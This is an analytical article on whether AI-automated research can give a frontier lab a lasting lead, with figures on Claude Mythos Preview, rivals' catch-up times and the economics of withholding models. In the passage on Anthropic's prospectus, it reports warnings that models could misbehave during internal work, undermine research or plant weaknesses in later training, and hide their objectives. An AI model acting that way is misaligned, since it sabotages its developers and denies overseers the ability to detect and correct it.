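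Models are worse at deciding what to try next. Anthropic asked its models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher was about to pursue a wrong approach. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

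Claude agents have also run a research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was for the stronger model to perform as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap to that level in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

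Sceptics can reply that choosing the right problem is the most important part of research. Anthropic answers that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Models are already good at that kind of work.

A harder limit is that the slowest parts of a process limit how fast the whole can go, which programmers call Amdahl's law. Anthropic's staff already struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, and however quickly a model designs experiments, running them still takes chips.

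Suppose AI speeds up only half of the research work, and the leader's model makes that half go eight times as fast as before while its rivals' models make it go four times as fast. Overall, the leader's research then goes 1.8 times as fast and the rivals' 1.6 times. In a year the leader makes about 21 months of progress, while the rivals make 19 plus 3 from imitation, so the six-month lead shrinks to five. If AI speeds up nine tenths of the work by the same factors, the leader makes 56 months of progress and the rivals 40, including imitation, so the lead grows to more than 22 months. A self-sustaining lead therefore becomes much more likely once AI speeds up nearly all of the work, provided the leader's model is that much more useful than its rivals'.

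Anthropic's figures don't show that it has such an advantage, because they compare its researchers with people who have no AI, and OpenAI's researchers have strong models too. If Mythos Preview had given Anthropic a decisive advantage from March, its lead would probably have widened by the end of the year. Instead, OpenAI took first place on Epoch AI's index in September, and the two companies were roughly level in November. This is only weak evidence about later years, since eight months is little time for faster research to show up in a finished model.

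### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's October prospectus describes AI-driven research as part of the business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its statement that the company's models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". After a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz concludes that recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", is the core business plan. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

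Anthropic's prospectus warns about losing to rivals, which implies that the company thinks they could close the loop first. If Anthropic were certain that its current lead would keep growing, it would have less reason to worry about that. The warning doesn't mean Anthropic expects to lose, because companies use a prospectus to warn of almost anything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

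The same passage describes how the loop could fail. Anthropic warns that if models misbehave while doing internal work, they could undermine its research or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. It also expects that measuring how well its models follow their intended goals may become harder, because they have become better at hiding their objectives. A provider that has to check everything its models do loses some of the speed it gained from them.

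### How long did the Mythos Preview lead last?

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case of a provider using a model before the public could buy it. Anthropic's researchers already had it when they answered the March survey. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software, because it considered the model too dangerous for general release.

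Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known software flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month, was about three months ahead of the trend, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was closer to four months.

| When, in 2026 | What rivals had reached |
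|---|---|
| Late April | GPT-5.5 was close to an early version of Mythos Preview but well behind the one Anthropic gave its partners |
| Late June | GPT-5.6 Sol nearly equalled Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting browser flaws |
| October | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale, and it performs about as well as Mythos 5, the June successor, in simulated attacks |
| November | Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights |

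The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the April models on simulated company networks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one attack in six of ten attempts and a second, which no other model had completed, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in three of ten. Anthropic was ahead, but GPT-5.5 also exceeded AISI's earlier trend, so the jump in ability wasn't unique to one company.

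OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, eighty days after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, citing OpenAI's own comparison, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5 percent on the browser test and Mythos Preview scored 74.2. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5, which scored 78. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. Mythos Preview's results on AISI's networks don't show that it could either, because those networks had no active defences.

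Reports seem to disagree about when open-weight models caught up with Claude Mythos. *Chinese AI lab says it can match Anthropic’s all-poweful Claude Mythos* (Mirchandani, 2026) relays a June Wall Street Journal report that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 could match Mythos in cybersecurity tasks. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Moonshot's autumn model the first open-weight model to reach that level on AISI's new, harder tests.

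Both can be right, because rivals can more easily match a model's ability to find flaws than its ability to exploit them. Epoch AI found it unclear whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Organisations using it reported far more flaws than before, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to search for them, so part of the increase may come from more searching.

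Anthropic's closest rival needed about three months to come near Mythos Preview on one important test of exploiting flaws, and developers of open-weight models needed about half a year to reach a similar level. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in attack skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. These delays are similar to the delays for general capability, even though Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from most customers.

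Restricting a model can stop rivals from training on its answers, but not from making the same advances independently. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after the first outsiders got access to Mythos Preview, too soon to have copied it. Nobody can tell whether open-weight developers would have caught up faster if they had had full access to Mythos Preview.

### Does it pay to hold a model back?

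Suppose a provider finishes a model that rivals will match in six months through their own research, or in four if they can buy access and learn from its answers. While it stays ahead, the model earns $1 billion a month after the cost of serving customers. If the provider starts selling access immediately, it earns $4 billion. If it waits three months, rivals continue their own research, so at most three months of the lead remain when sales begin, and the provider earns no more than $3 billion.

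Holding the model back must therefore bring at least $1 billion in other benefits. Faster internal research doesn't automatically count, because the provider can use the model for research while also selling it. The extra benefit comes from keeping the model away from rivals' researchers and from running experiments on chips that would otherwise serve customers. The second benefit could be large when chips are scarce. But the provider also needs revenue to rent more chips, and a long delay reduces that revenue.

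Withholding a model also makes a lead harder to measure. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview was stronger than the one it had tested first, so a provider can improve a model without announcing a new one. Public scores could stay close while one company moved far ahead in private. To charge customers for that lead, though, the company would have to release something better, which would reveal the gap.

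### Rivals and governments

Several companies are trying to build the same loop. In spring 2026 OpenAI sponsored a conference on recursive self-improvement that drew researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Information, and the startup Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million. Chips are scarce, and Google and Meta can pay for computing out of their advertising income, so a loop that depends on money could help a rich follower overtake the company with the best model.

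Governments can interfere with any part of the loop. Export controls limit Chinese developers' access to chips. American companies face restrictions too. According to the security company MindFort, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the US government had approved. A rule that delays sales but allows internal use would cost the leader revenue while letting its research continue. A government could also require a provider to open a restricted model to more users, which would make the model easier to copy.

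Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a government can also act against one provider. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, though Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could make other customers delay purchases. Nolan also lists nationalisation among the political risks.

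If companies agreed to slow down together, the loop would slow for all of them. Anthropic says it expects it would slow or pause development if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it doesn't plan to stop alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's researchers write that a pause by one lab would only change which company is in front. A company with a self-sustaining lead could stop for a few months without losing it, so Anthropic evidently doesn't believe it has one.
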